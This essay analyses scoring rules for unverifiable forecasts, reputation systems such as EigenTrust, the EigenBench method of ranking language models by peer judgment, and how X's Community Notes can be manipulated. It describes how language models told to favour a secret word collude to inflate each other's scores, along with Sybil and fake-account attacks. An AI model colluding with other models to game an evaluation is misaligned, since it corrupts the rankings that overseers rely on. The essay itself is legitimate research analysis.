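Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may copy an expected bias, ignore private information, be lazy or collude. They mainly address this by choosing forecasters carefully. If everyone on both teams has a strong record and knows that the others do too, the best guess at the other team's forecast is the best guess at the truth. Forecasters who can't talk to each other can then coordinate by trying to be accurate. To discourage laziness and collusion, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team members anonymous,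 using more than two teams, and requiring people to contribute to discussions.

In their example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each would answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search and 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer, so any of the three numbers is a stable outcome. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they must do it too to win.

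For real use, Karger and colleagues recommend the version that compares each forecaster with the other team's median. If only one member of a team of fifty is diligent, the median stays where the other 49 put it, and the other team does best by predicting the lazy answer. Diligent forecasters would have to make up about half of each team for the rule to reward careful work. The argument also requires careful people to reach the same answer, which the specialists and superforecasters in the survival tournament never did.

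Large teams are the proposed remedy for private information. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, the whole team misses it 61% of the time, and the forecaster who found it should report 48% instead of 30%. A team of a dozen, like those in the COVID-19 tournament, would miss the document 28% of the time even if each member had a 10% chance of finding it. The calculation also assumes that one person who finds the document can persuade the rest of the team.

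A survey after the COVID-19 tournament gives the most direct evidence of how skilled forecasters behave. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at 15%. As reasons, seven people said their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, four said they expected the other team to be biased, and three said they thought they had information the other team lacked. These are the problems expected from the formula, and they appeared in a group chosen to avoid them, though the stated differences were modest. People may also understate such behaviour in a survey.

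*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a different way to bring out private information. Forecasters report in sequence, and after each report the market closes with some probability. The organiser pays all but a few of them according to how close they came to the final forecast, which is a better stand-in for the truth because the final forecaster has more information than the earlier ones. Someone who has found the document can report 30% and expect later forecasters to take it into account, whereas a separate team would never see the report. The method still requires later forecasters to believe that a surprising report reflects real knowledge.

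### Predicting a researcher's verdicts

An organiser can also ask forecasters to predict the judgments of one trusted person. In a 2019 experiment, that person was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in non-fiction books. She chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, including one that Britain's laws had favoured industry more than those of continental Europe. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded the probability she expected to give it after proper research. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of work.

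The organisers drew eight of the ten claims at random, and Van Nostrand spent six hours researching them. Because forecasters didn't know which claims she would check, they had a reason to work on all of them. If she checked a smaller share of the claims, the same six hours could support forecasts on a hundred claims.

*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports results for 19 people from a mailing list for forecasting experiments and for a group of online crowd workers. Some of the 19 were as skilled as superforecasters, and their group's average forecast scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. The crowd workers' average forecast scored about as badly as giving such an event a 5% chance, and so did Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates.

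The organisers compared the value of the forecasts with their cost. They measured value as the improvement over the three-minute estimates, relative to the improvement from Van Nostrand's own research, with more weight on important claims. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports that money spent on the mailing-list group returned 72% as much as paying Van Nostrand directly. Each forecast cost 120% as much as her own research, counting the value of everyone's time except the organisers'. The group therefore supplied about 86% of the improvement (0.72 × 1.2) and saved the researcher's time, but at a higher cost.

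The return on the crowd workers was negative because their average forecast predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions less accurately than her own three-minute estimates did. They didn't know who the judge was and worked under tighter time limits, so this doesn't show that crowd workers can't do the task. The favourable result is also fragile, since it rests on eight claims and forecasters in two smaller, earlier trials predicted the judge's conclusions poorly.

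### Bias, influence and missing checks

If the judge is biased, forecasters have to predict the bias. Someone who believes a claim has a 30% chance of being true but expects the judge to say 60% should report 60%, just as they would when predicting another team. A commenter on the experiment observed that the scheme doesn't reward forecasters for telling the judge about a bias. Unlike the teams in reciprocal scoring, the judge isn't trying to predict anyone. If the judge would be 10 points too high, forecasters who predict the judge perfectly will also be 10 points too high, but their expectations of each other can't push the forecast any further.

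The organisers suggest using several judges, asking for more detailed reasoning, and scoring judges on how well they predict their own conclusions after further research. Van Nostrand spent three more hours on two of the claims and reread her notes on the others a week later, and her verdicts were consistent. That suggests she was reliable, but a biased judge can be consistent too. The organisers also propose asking forecasters for their own beliefs as well as their predictions. A forecaster who predicts the judge accurately but disagrees may know something the judge doesn't. But forecasters have no incentive to state their beliefs honestly if the organiser doesn't score them.

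If the judge reads the forecasts before deciding, they can influence the verdict and make the forecasters look more accurate. Suppose the judge would have said 60% alone but moves halfway toward the forecasters' average of 40%. The verdict is then 50%, so the average appears to be 10 points off instead of 20, and its penalty under squared error falls by three quarters. If the judge adopts the average, its measured error is zero, whatever the forecasters predicted.

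The organisers tried to prevent this by giving Van Nostrand the forecasters' sources and arguments with all probabilities and personal opinions removed. She saw the full comments only after reaching her verdicts, and she changed none of the verdicts. Passing on the evidence helps because forecasters who know something unusual can expect the judge to learn it too. But the forecasters still influence which evidence the judge sees. The organisers acknowledge the danger of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and suggest repeating the test on claims with known answers, without showing the judge any comments.

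Checks can be rare as long as forecasters believe they will happen and the prizes grow as checks become rarer. Suppose careful work on a claim costs a forecaster $10 worth of time. The work is worthwhile only if it raises their prize on a checked claim by at least $12.50 when the judge checks 80% of claims, $100 at 10% and $1,000 at 1%. If the judge never checks, no prize is large enough, and an organiser who still wants to pay for performance can only compare the forecasts with each other, which brings back the problems of reciprocal scoring.

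### Forecasts of human extinction

Forecasters also can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* illustrates this with a firm that asks an employee to estimate its risk of bankruptcy. If the firm can pay only when it survives, the employee's best answer is zero. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem because the organiser can pay as soon as both teams have answered.

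Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed pairing every long-run question with a second one that asks for the other team's median forecast. They call measures of how well people predict each other *intersubjective*. They expect forecasts rewarded this way to lose accuracy more slowly over longer horizons than forecasts whose feedback takes decades, but this is a conjecture.

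They would also have teams write explanations to persuade each other, and would score those explanations against outcomes. If an explanation moves a reader's forecast from 40% to 60%, its author gains 0.20 when the event happens, because the reader's Brier penalty falls from 0.36 to 0.16. The author loses the same amount when it doesn't happen. Outcomes provide a check on these scores, at least for short-run questions. Forecasts of what a policy would achieve lack that check, and the proposal acknowledges that teams may agree on them because of a shared misconception.

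The survival tournament applied some of these ideas by offering bonuses for persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of other participants' views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates for every source of risk. In the tournament's published paper, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

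The pattern could appear even if the lower estimates are no more credible. Suppose everyone guesses that the typical view lies halfway between their own view and the true median. Their error in predicting others is then half their distance from the median, so ranking people by this skill is the same as ranking them by closeness to the median. When the median is a few percent, an estimate can be tens of points above it but only a few points below. The worst predictors would then be people with high estimates, whether or not those estimates are right.

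Large disagreements also make it harder for forecasters to coordinate on accurate answers. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people worked together on their disagreement about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If an organiser made these groups the two teams, and each expected honest answers from the other, the concerned group should report 0.12% and the sceptics 20%. Both would then score badly. Assigning people to teams at random avoids this problem, but the forecast then depends on how many people from each group the organiser recruited.

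The questions about AI progress show that a strong record doesn't rule out a shared error. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Suppose a forecaster had believed the chance was 50%. If the organiser had scored them against the superforecasters' figure, the penalty would have been 0.23 for reporting 50% and zero for reporting 2.3%. If the organiser had scored them against the outcome, the penalties would have been 0.25 and 0.95.

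That question was unusual. Across all 38 resolved questions, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so predicting the median would usually have been a sensible goal. But an organiser can't easily tell in advance which questions will be exceptions, and exceptions are likely among questions about new technologies.

The institute needs to know whether people who predicted other people's judgments well in 2022 also predicted events well before it can decide whether to give intersubjective scores any weight. It can make a first comparison using the 38 resolved questions, and the next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

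## Trust computed from the trust of others: EigenTrust and EigenBench

Reciprocal scoring works best when the organiser already knows which forecasters are skilled. An organiser who doesn't know can ask the participants whom they trust, and give more weight to the opinions of people whom others trust. Everyone's weight then depends on everyone else's, but there is a standard way to calculate such weights. Google's PageRank uses it to rank web pages, counting a link for more if it comes from a highly ranked page, and the Eigenfactor score does the same for academic journals.

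### How EigenTrust works

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applied the idea to file-sharing networks, whose members ("peers") download files directly from each other. Peers were anonymous, and some flooded the networks with fake files. EigenTrust gives each peer a trust score, which other peers use to decide where to download from.

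1. Each peer counts its good downloads from every other peer and subtracts the bad ones. Negative totals become zero.
2. Each peer's totals are divided by their sum, so that everyone has the same amount of trust to give.
3. A peer's score is the trust it receives from others, weighted by their own scores. The calculation starts with provisional scores and repeats until they stop changing.
4. In every round, a fixed share of all trust goes to a few peers whom the organiser trusts beforehand.

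Suppose a peer has had nine good downloads and one bad one from Ann, three good and one bad from Ben, and one good and three bad from Cal. Subtracting bad downloads from good gives scores of 8, 2 and −2. EigenTrust sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the sum, so the peer gives Ann 80% of its trust, Ben 20% and Cal none. The division stops dishonest peers from giving each other unlimited trust. But setting negative scores to zero loses information, because Cal now gets the same score as a stranger.

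Suppose a peer has had a bad experience with Cal, and places 80% of its trust in Ann and 20% in Ben. If Ann gives Cal half of her trust and Ben gives Cal a quarter of his, Cal still gets 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45% when the peer relies on their opinions. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that peers can blend the final scores with their own ratings to avoid relying on someone who has treated them badly.

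Let cᵢⱼ be the share of its trust that peer i gives to peer j, let a be the reserved share, and let pⱼ be the part of it that goes to j. The final scores t satisfy

tⱼ = (1 − a) Σᵢ tᵢcᵢⱼ + apⱼ.

The scores are an *eigenvector*, a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by a matrix. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

EigenTrust assumes that peers who supply genuine files are also likely to rate others honestly. If they don't, their good record as suppliers gives them influence that they can misuse as raters.

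### A clique that trusts only itself

Suppose honest peers give 90% of their trust to each other and 10% to a dishonest clique, perhaps because its members sometimes supply good files. The organiser reserves 20% of all trust for honest peers. If the clique's members also give 90% of their trust to honest peers and 10% to the clique, the clique receives 10% of the remaining 80%, or 8% of all trust.

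If the clique's members trust only each other, they pass on none of the trust they receive. The clique's share k then satisfies

k = 0.8 × [0.1 × (1 − k) + k],

which gives k = 0.08/0.28, or 29%.

With no reserved share, the clique gains a tenth of the honest peers' trust in each round and never gives any back. If the honest peers start with 90% of all trust, they have 31% after ten rounds, and their share keeps shrinking towards zero.

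The reserved share limits the clique's gain, but the clique still gets more than three times as much influence by trusting only itself as it would by rating like everyone else. Reserving 50% would cut its share from 29% to 9%, but would make the scores depend much more on the organiser's initial choice of peers. If the reserved 20% is split equally among three peers and one of them secretly belongs to the clique, the clique ends up with 52%. Kamvar and colleagues therefore advise choosing very few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers.

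### Simulated attacks

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with 60 ordinary honest peers, three pre-trusted ones and a varying number of attackers. Peers usually chose a source with probability proportional to its trust score, but had a 10% chance of trying one with no trust, so that newcomers could build a reputation. Honest peers supplied a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

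In one attack, the attackers always supplied fake files and gave all their trust to each other. When they made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Kamvar and colleagues report that such a collective would gain heavily if there were no pre-trusted peers, as in the two-group example.

In a network of 53 honest peers and 20 attackers, the attackers did the most damage when half of the files they supplied were genuine. At that rate, 28% of all downloads were fake.

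Attackers could do better still by dividing the work. Some acted as "spies", who supplied only genuine files and gave all the trust they earned to accomplices who supplied fakes. To cause 5,000 fake downloads, the attackers had to supply about 400 genuine files, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed real and fake files. The spies exploit the assumption that people who supply good files also rate others honestly, and their own uploads don't reveal them as attackers.

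These results assume that the network computes the scores correctly. In practice, peers would calculate scores for each other and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a collective with more than 40% of the network could corrupt the calculation. EigenTrust also doesn't stop a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred downloads and behaves well otherwise. Its score stays high because most of its files are good, even though one bad file may do great damage.

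Trust scores can drift without any attackers. In a simulation with 20 honest peers, Kamvar and colleagues had everyone download from the most trusted source available. One peer, a different one in each run, eventually supplied almost every file it could. Its downloads earned it good ratings, which brought more downloads, so its lead came largely from early luck. Choosing sources with probability proportional to trust spread the downloads much more evenly.

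### Fake accounts

A peer with a bad reputation may abandon its account and open a new one. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) calls this whitewashing. EigenTrust discourages it by starting newcomers with no trust. But thousands of Sybil accounts could still take over the 10% of choices open to unknown peers and crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making accounts harder to open, for example by requiring a puzzle that computers of the time couldn't solve.

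Fake accounts can also raise the score of an existing one. Suppose a single dishonest account receives 10% of the honest peers' trust and can't rate itself. With a 20% reserved share, it ends up with 7.4% of all trust if it gives its own trust to the honest peers. If it instead creates one fake account and the two give each other all their trust, the original account gets 15.9% and the fake one 12.7%. PageRank has the same weakness. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, note that a page can often triple or quadruple its score by linking only to a partner that links back.

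Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, prove that no *symmetric* reputation rule can prevent all such gains. A symmetric rule uses only the pattern of ratings and gives no particular member special treatment. An attacker could copy the whole network using fake accounts, and a symmetric rule must give the copy of the most trusted member the same score as the original, because their positions are identical. According to Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, the impossibility holds for rankings even when attackers can add only one account.

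A rule that resists Sybil accounts must therefore favour somebody, usually by measuring trust from the viewpoint of a chosen member. Favouring somebody isn't enough, though, since EigenTrust with its pre-trusted peers still rewards the two-account loop. Loiseau describes two other rules that do better.

*Max-flow* treats ratings as pipes and scores a member by how much trust can flow to it from a chosen starting member. Creating fake accounts doesn't widen the pipes leading to the attacker, so none of the attacker's accounts can score higher than the original did. The attacker might still rise in the ranking by reducing the flow to others. *PathRank* scores members by the shortest chain of trust from the starting member, which prevents both. The attacker can lower the scores only of members whose shortest chain passes through the attacker, and they already rank below the attacker. But because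 only the shortest chain counts, ten independent recommendations may count for no more than one.

A trust rule can stop any one account from gaining and still let a group of accounts gain together. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that max-flow lets an attacker benefit from the combined reputation of many fake accounts. Max-flow calculates each account's score separately, so if 10 units of trust can reach the attacker, the same 10 can flow on to each of 100 fakes, which can then each score 10 and together score 1,000. This makes a forum that adds up reputation-weighted votes vulnerable, though a download service that chooses one source may be safe.

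Hopcroft and Sheldon consider Cheng and Friedman's standard very strong and aim to limit the gain instead. They imagine someone following recommendations from member to member, with a fixed chance of starting again at each step. An account's score is the probability that this person reaches it before the first restart. An account can't change its score through its own recommendations, because the search follows them only after reaching it. If the search always starts from honest peers and has a 20% chance of restarting at each step, the account in the example scores 0.29 with or without its fake partner. Christiano's *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016) also proves a strong guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions about users, so Cheng and Friedman's result doesn't rule out useful protection.

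EigenKarma, a proposed voting system for online communities, deliberately has no overall score. Instead, it calculates trust separately for each reader, starting with the authors that reader has upvoted and extending a little trust to the people those authors have upvoted. A million fake upvotes have no effect on a reader whose trust network doesn't include the accounts that gave them. However, newcomers may struggle to be noticed, and in an early version anyone could learn roughly whom a user trusted by opening a new account and upvoting that user. A ministry that needs one forecast would also still have to choose whose trust network to use.

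### Language models as judges of each other

In the blog post *Eigenmorality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed applying this kind of calculation to ethics. Aaronson starts from the circular definition that a moral person cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. Everyone's moral score can then be calculated from a record of who cooperates with whom. But if 98% of people are kind to each other and cruel to the remaining 2%, who are cruel in return, the majority will score as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil. Aaronson concludes that such scores can't replace moral debate, partly because choosing how to calculate them is itself a moral judgment.

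*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), inspired by eigenmorality, ranks language models by how well they fit a "constitution", a written list of values. Two models answer a question, often one taken from the forum AskReddit, and a third model judges which answer fits the constitution better. The models giving answers don't see the constitution, and the judge isn't told which models wrote the answers. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and if it prefers a different answer each time, the result counts as a tie.

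The researchers use about 30,000 comparisons to estimate how likely each judge would be to pick each model's answer as the best of all. These probabilities replace the ratings used in EigenTrust. A model's final score is the share of time it would spend as judge if every judge handed its role to the model it thought had answered best.

Chang and colleagues assume that the better a model's behaviour fits a constitution, the better it judges whether others fit it. They doubt that this holds for every value, and suggest that kind models probably judge kindness better, but plainspoken models may not judge plainspokenness better. The assumption resembles the one that spies exploit in EigenTrust. A model could also recognise conservative answers well without giving them, and the method would then give a good judge less influence.

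### Recovering a ranking without the answers

To test the method where correct answers exist, Chang and colleagues used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They had 15 models choose between each other's answers without an answer key, and calculated trust scores from the choices. Turning the resulting ranking into the true one would take 12 swaps of neighbouring models. Kendall's tau was about 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

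This is strong evidence that models' opinions of each other's answers can reveal who is more accurate. Most of the success came from separating strong models from weak ones. The method put the four weakest models in the right order, but it misordered nine of the 28 pairs among the eight strongest, out of 12 errors in total. It ranked Kimi K2, the third most accurate model, eighth. The expected scores for forecasters had the same weakness.

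The test supports peer judgment more than it supports giving better models more weight. The highest trust score was only 1.6 times the lowest, so a plain average of the same judgments would probably have produced a similar ranking. The setting was also favourable, because the models got about 60% of the questions right on average, and agreement tends to identify the better members of a group when most of the group is right. For a constitution about kindness, there is no answer key to check whether most of the models are right.

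### Comparing models with people

Chang and colleagues compared the models' judgments of kindness with those of seven people, including some of the researchers. Each person judged about 50 pairs of answers on eight criteria. The researchers converted each judge's preferences into shares of trust for the eight models, then added up the differences between each two judges' shares. The average total was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The researchers conclude that models agree with people about as closely as people agree with each other.

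The first figure, however, includes each person's difference from themselves, which is always zero. Without those seven zeros, the average difference between two people is about 0.37, so the models were closer to people than people were to each other. This doesn't necessarily mean the models are good judges, because with so few comparisons per person, chance adds more to the difference between two people than to the difference between a person and a model. A judge whose preferences lie near the middle of the group can also be closer to everyone than the people are to each other. Seven people, some of whom designed the method, are too few to show what people in general mean by kindness.

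### Adding models to the group

A model's score depends on which other models are in the group. Chang and colleagues began with four models and added two versions of Anthropic's Claude. On their scale, 1500 means an equal share of trust, and they rescaled the original four models' scores to keep the comparison fair.

| Model | Score among the original four | Change with Claude 3.5 Haiku | Change with Claude 4 Sonnet | Change with both |
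|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1564 | +1 | +11 | +10 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1482 | +2 | −5 | +5 |
| Grok 4 | 1501 | −2 | −15 | −23 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1424 | −1 | +4 | +4 |

The shifts are small, but Grok 4 fell from second to third among the original four, and its share of their trust fell by about 12%. Claude 4 Sonnet gained 13 points when Claude 3.5 Haiku joined the group, which might suggest related models favour each other. But Haiku lost seven points when Sonnet joined, so the evidence is mixed.

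Chang and colleagues also tested deliberate favouritism, similar to what biologists call the "greenbeard effect", in which carriers of a trait recognise and help each other. They told copies of GPT 4.1 Mini to include the word "plebeian" in every answer and to prefer answers that contained it. They then added up to five of these copies to a group of three ordinary personas, versions of a model given different instructions about its character.

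The greenbeards' scores rose rapidly as their number grew, although they didn't always follow the instruction to favour each other. Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful instruction would let the greenbeards dominate the ranking once they were a majority. The paper reports that the three ordinary personas' scores barely changed, but the average of those three scores was held fixed. The result therefore shows only how the three compared with each other, not how much trust they lost to the greenbeards.

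The two-group example suggests that a majority may not even be necessary. If ordinary models give a fraction x of their trust to the greenbeards and the greenbeards give a fraction y of theirs back, the greenbeards' share with no reserved trust is

x / (x + y).

With x at 10% and y at 1%, the greenbeards would have 91% of all trust, however few of them there were. A smaller group would usually attract less trust from others, which would lower x, but it could compensate by lowering y. Reserving 20% of trust for the ordinary models would reduce the greenbeards' share to 28%.

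### Values or shared taste

Models can favour each other without a secret word. Suppose two families of models write in different styles. Family A gives 40% of its trust to family B, and B gives only 20% of its trust to A. By the same formula, B ends up with two thirds of all trust. B may deserve this because its answers are better, or its members may rate their own style more highly, but the scores are the same in both cases.

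The results show that EigenBench measures more than a general liking for certain models. Among eight models, Kimi K2 came first on a constitution for deep ecology, which values nature for its own sake, and last on one for conservatism, while Grok 4 did the opposite. A taste for one model's prose can't easily explain this reversal. Training also changed scores in the expected direction. A small Llama model scored 1426 on a constitution about being loving, the lowest of six models, while a version trained on that constitution scored 1573. However, some of the judges in that test were loving versions of the same model, which may have raised the trained version's score.

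Judges can agree that a value matters and still interpret it differently. When Chang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the personas of 20 historical figures, the personas' judgments of kindness varied along a line from secular figures, such as Lenin and Feynman, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis. Adding more religious personas could therefore change which answers count as kind. Scores also depend on the choice of questions. Grok 4's kindness score was 1468 on questions from AskReddit and 1559 on questions volunteers had put to a chatbot, a larger shift than any caused by adding models.

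Chang and colleagues describe an optional version of EigenBench that reserves some trust for scores based on human judgments, just as EigenTrust reserves some for pre-trusted peers. When they tried it with two people, the models' own scores generally fell between the scores each person would have given, so moving towards one person usually meant moving away from the other. Using human judges to anchor the ranking therefore requires someone to decide whose idea of kindness it should follow.

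Researchers could test for shared taste by having one model rewrite every answer in the same style before the judges see it. If the ranking changed a lot, style probably explained much of the original ranking. If it stayed the same, the judges could still share a mistaken idea of kindness learned from similar training data. To detect that, researchers would need a larger group of people who had no part in designing the method to judge the same answers.

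## How X's Community Notes weighs its raters

EigenTrust lets a group gain influence when its members trust only each other. Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, is meant to prevent this by giving little weight to agreement among people who usually agree. Users write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other users rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if people who tend to disagree with each other support it, an approach called *bridging*. Agreement across viewpoints is the proxy for a note's accuracy and usefulness.

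Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch and originally used majority rule. Bridging replaced majority rule in March 2022, as described in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). The company announced the change publicly and showed raters a banner about it, so raters knew the rule had changed. Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar systems.

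### From proposed note to public display

1. A contributor writes a note on a post. Contributors need a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent rule violations. They start by rating other people's notes, and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the final results.
2. Other contributors rate the note "Helpful" (1), "Somewhat Helpful" (0.5) or "Not Helpful" (0).
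3. An algorithm gives the note a quality score and updates it as ratings arrive.
4. If the score passes about 0.40, everyone can see the note under the post. A very low score marks it as not helpful. Otherwise it stays in a category called "Needs More Ratings", where only contributors see it.

Most notes never leave the Needs More Ratings category. In January 2025 it held 88.1% of the 1.85 million notes written by then, while 7.9% had Helpful status, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and X's Community Notes team.

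The algorithm models each rating as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the global average, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, iₙ is the note's quality, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's viewpoint. The algorithm finds the values that best fit everyone's ratings, so two people who usually rate notes the same way end up with similar viewpoints. Each viewpoint is a single number on a scale that usually corresponds to political orientation, although X doesn't ask raters about their politics. Selvam and colleagues warn that with more dimensions, the algorithm might bridge differences in tone or humour instead.

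The fitting procedure penalises large values, and does so five times as heavily for quality and leniency as for viewpoints. So if shared viewpoints can explain why people like a note, the algorithm attributes most of their support to those viewpoints and little to the note's quality.

### Why one-sided support counts for little

Suppose the global average and every rater's leniency are both 0.17, as in Selvam and colleagues. Each rater's viewpoint is either −0.5 or +0.5, and each note has 20 ratings, the average for all notes.

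| Raters at −0.5 | Raters at +0.5 | Share rating it Helpful | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Helpful | None | 100% | 0.28 |
| 16 Helpful | 4 Not Helpful | 80% | 0.17 |
| 9 Helpful, 1 Not Helpful | 9 Helpful, 1 Not Helpful | 90% | 0.49 |
| 10 Helpful | 10 Helpful | 100% | 0.57 |

The first note has unanimous support but stays hidden. Each Helpful rating is 0.66 above what the global average and leniency predict, and the viewpoint term accounts for about half of that. In the last row, the same term would raise the prediction for one side and lower it for the other, so the quality score has to account for the support from both sides.

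When the two sides are the same size, the score in this example is (p − 0.34)/1.15, where p is the share of all raters who choose Helpful. A note therefore needs more than 80% of raters to choose Helpful. Even if everyone on one side does, more than 60% of the other side must too, so a large minority on one side can block a note that most raters support.

### Filtering raters by the final result

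X runs the calculation twice. After the first round it removes raters with poor records, and the second round uses only the remaining ratings. The weight is therefore all or nothing. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of the official documentation, defines the rater's score as

(s − 10h) / t,

where t is the number of the person's valid ratings, s is how many of them matched the note's final status, and h is how many notes they rated Helpful that other raters overwhelmingly judged to be harassment or abuse. A rater needs at least 0.66 to count in the second round. Someone with 70 matches in 100 valid ratings passes with 0.70, but a single endorsement of an abusive note would lower that to 0.60 and exclude them.

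A rating is valid only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note's first verdict, and if the note eventually receives a verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful. The timing rules stop people from raising their scores by rating notes whose results they already know.

Under the filter, raters must use one rating both to judge the note honestly and to predict what others will decide. Suppose a rater thinks a note is accurate but expects a 70% chance that any verdict will be Not Helpful. The rater would expect an honest rating to match the verdict 30% of the time and a dishonest one 70%. Voters in some prediction-market disputes face a similar choice with money at stake.

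The pressure to conform is uneven, because a score of 0.90 gives a rater no more weight than a score of 0.66, the cutoff. Someone who matched 90 of 100 verdicts could have disagreed with 24 more and still passed. People who often disagree with the consensus have a much smaller margin, but they can avoid falling below the cutoff by rating only easy cases, such as obvious scams.

The score also leaves out many ratings on divisive notes. If one side rates an accurate note Not Helpful and the note never gets a verdict, none of the ratings on it count toward anyone's score. The raters who blocked the note aren't penalized, and they can keep a good score by matching the consensus on notes about scams.

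X runs separate models for some topics, and Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) explains that these work best without the filter because it would remove too many ratings. The same page describes an additional check similar to the surprisingly popular rule. If people call a note incorrect unusually often when the model predicts they won't, the note needs a higher score or may not appear at all. The model makes the prediction, so raters don't have to predict each other's answers.

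Bertani and colleagues found that polarisation fell after bridging replaced majority rule. People may have begun rating more fairly or learned which ratings the new algorithm would reward. Either would make the ratings look less partisan, so accuracy has to be checked separately.

### Manufacturing agreement across viewpoints

The algorithm infers an account's viewpoint only from how it has rated other notes, so one person can make several accounts appear to disagree. If those accounts then all support the same note, the algorithm treats their support as agreement across viewpoints. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes to acquire an assigned viewpoint. Their viewpoints ended up ranging from about −0.4 to 0.4, which covers much of the spectrum.

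The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would push real notes past the threshold. They considered only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. Among those with at least ten ratings and a score below the median of 0.24, 10.7% could reach the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. This percentage, the study's main figure, is a share of that group, not of all notes or of the notes that X displays.

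| Score before the extra ratings | Movable with viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Movable with viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all undisplayed notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure is based on accounts that can take any viewpoint from −1 to 1. With the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached, it is 7.0%. Nearly all of the vulnerable notes in the lower half are near the top of that half, and so few ratings can't move the worst notes. An accurate note can also score below 0.24 if only one side likes it, so a low score doesn't mean that a note is false.

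Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note at $30.50. That covers a month of phone service for ten accounts at $3 each, plus ten ratings at five cents each. The estimate leaves out the earlier ratings that gave the accounts their viewpoints. If each account rated 100 notes first, as in the simulation, that would add about $50 at the same price per rating. The total would still be low, and someone could reuse the accounts for other notes.

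### A Not Helpful rating that raises the score

Selvam and colleagues also found that a Not Helpful rating can raise a note's score. In their example, the existing raters all have viewpoints close to −0.5 and rate the note Helpful. A new rater with a viewpoint of −1 then rates it Not Helpful. If the variance of the existing raters' viewpoints is below about 0.25, the Not Helpful rating raises the quality score more than a Helpful rating from the same person would.

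The first note in the earlier table has 20 Helpful ratings from people at −0.5 and a score of 0.28. One Not Helpful rating from someone at −1 raises the score to 0.43, above the threshold, while a Helpful rating from the same person raises it only to 0.31.

This happens because the algorithm had attributed much of the support to a viewpoint that the note and its raters shared, in which case someone further in the same direction should like the note even more. When that person dislikes it, a shared viewpoint explains the support less well, so the algorithm attributes more of the support to the note's quality. The calculation holds the raters' viewpoints fixed and leaves out X's other safeguards, one of which would keep this note hidden because nobody at +0.5 has endorsed it. Selvam and colleagues expect such cases to be rare.

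### Safeguards and the use of solicited ratings

The $30.50 estimate applies only to the core model. X has several further checks, which affect manufactured agreement differently.

- Correlated rater detection looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns. It can discard their ratings or recalculate scores without them. This becomes more effective if someone keeps reusing the same accounts.
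- A second check recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the new score is too low, the note needs more ratings.
- A displayed note must have at least four Helpful ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the viewpoint scale. This adds little protection here, because the accounts have already been spread across both sides.

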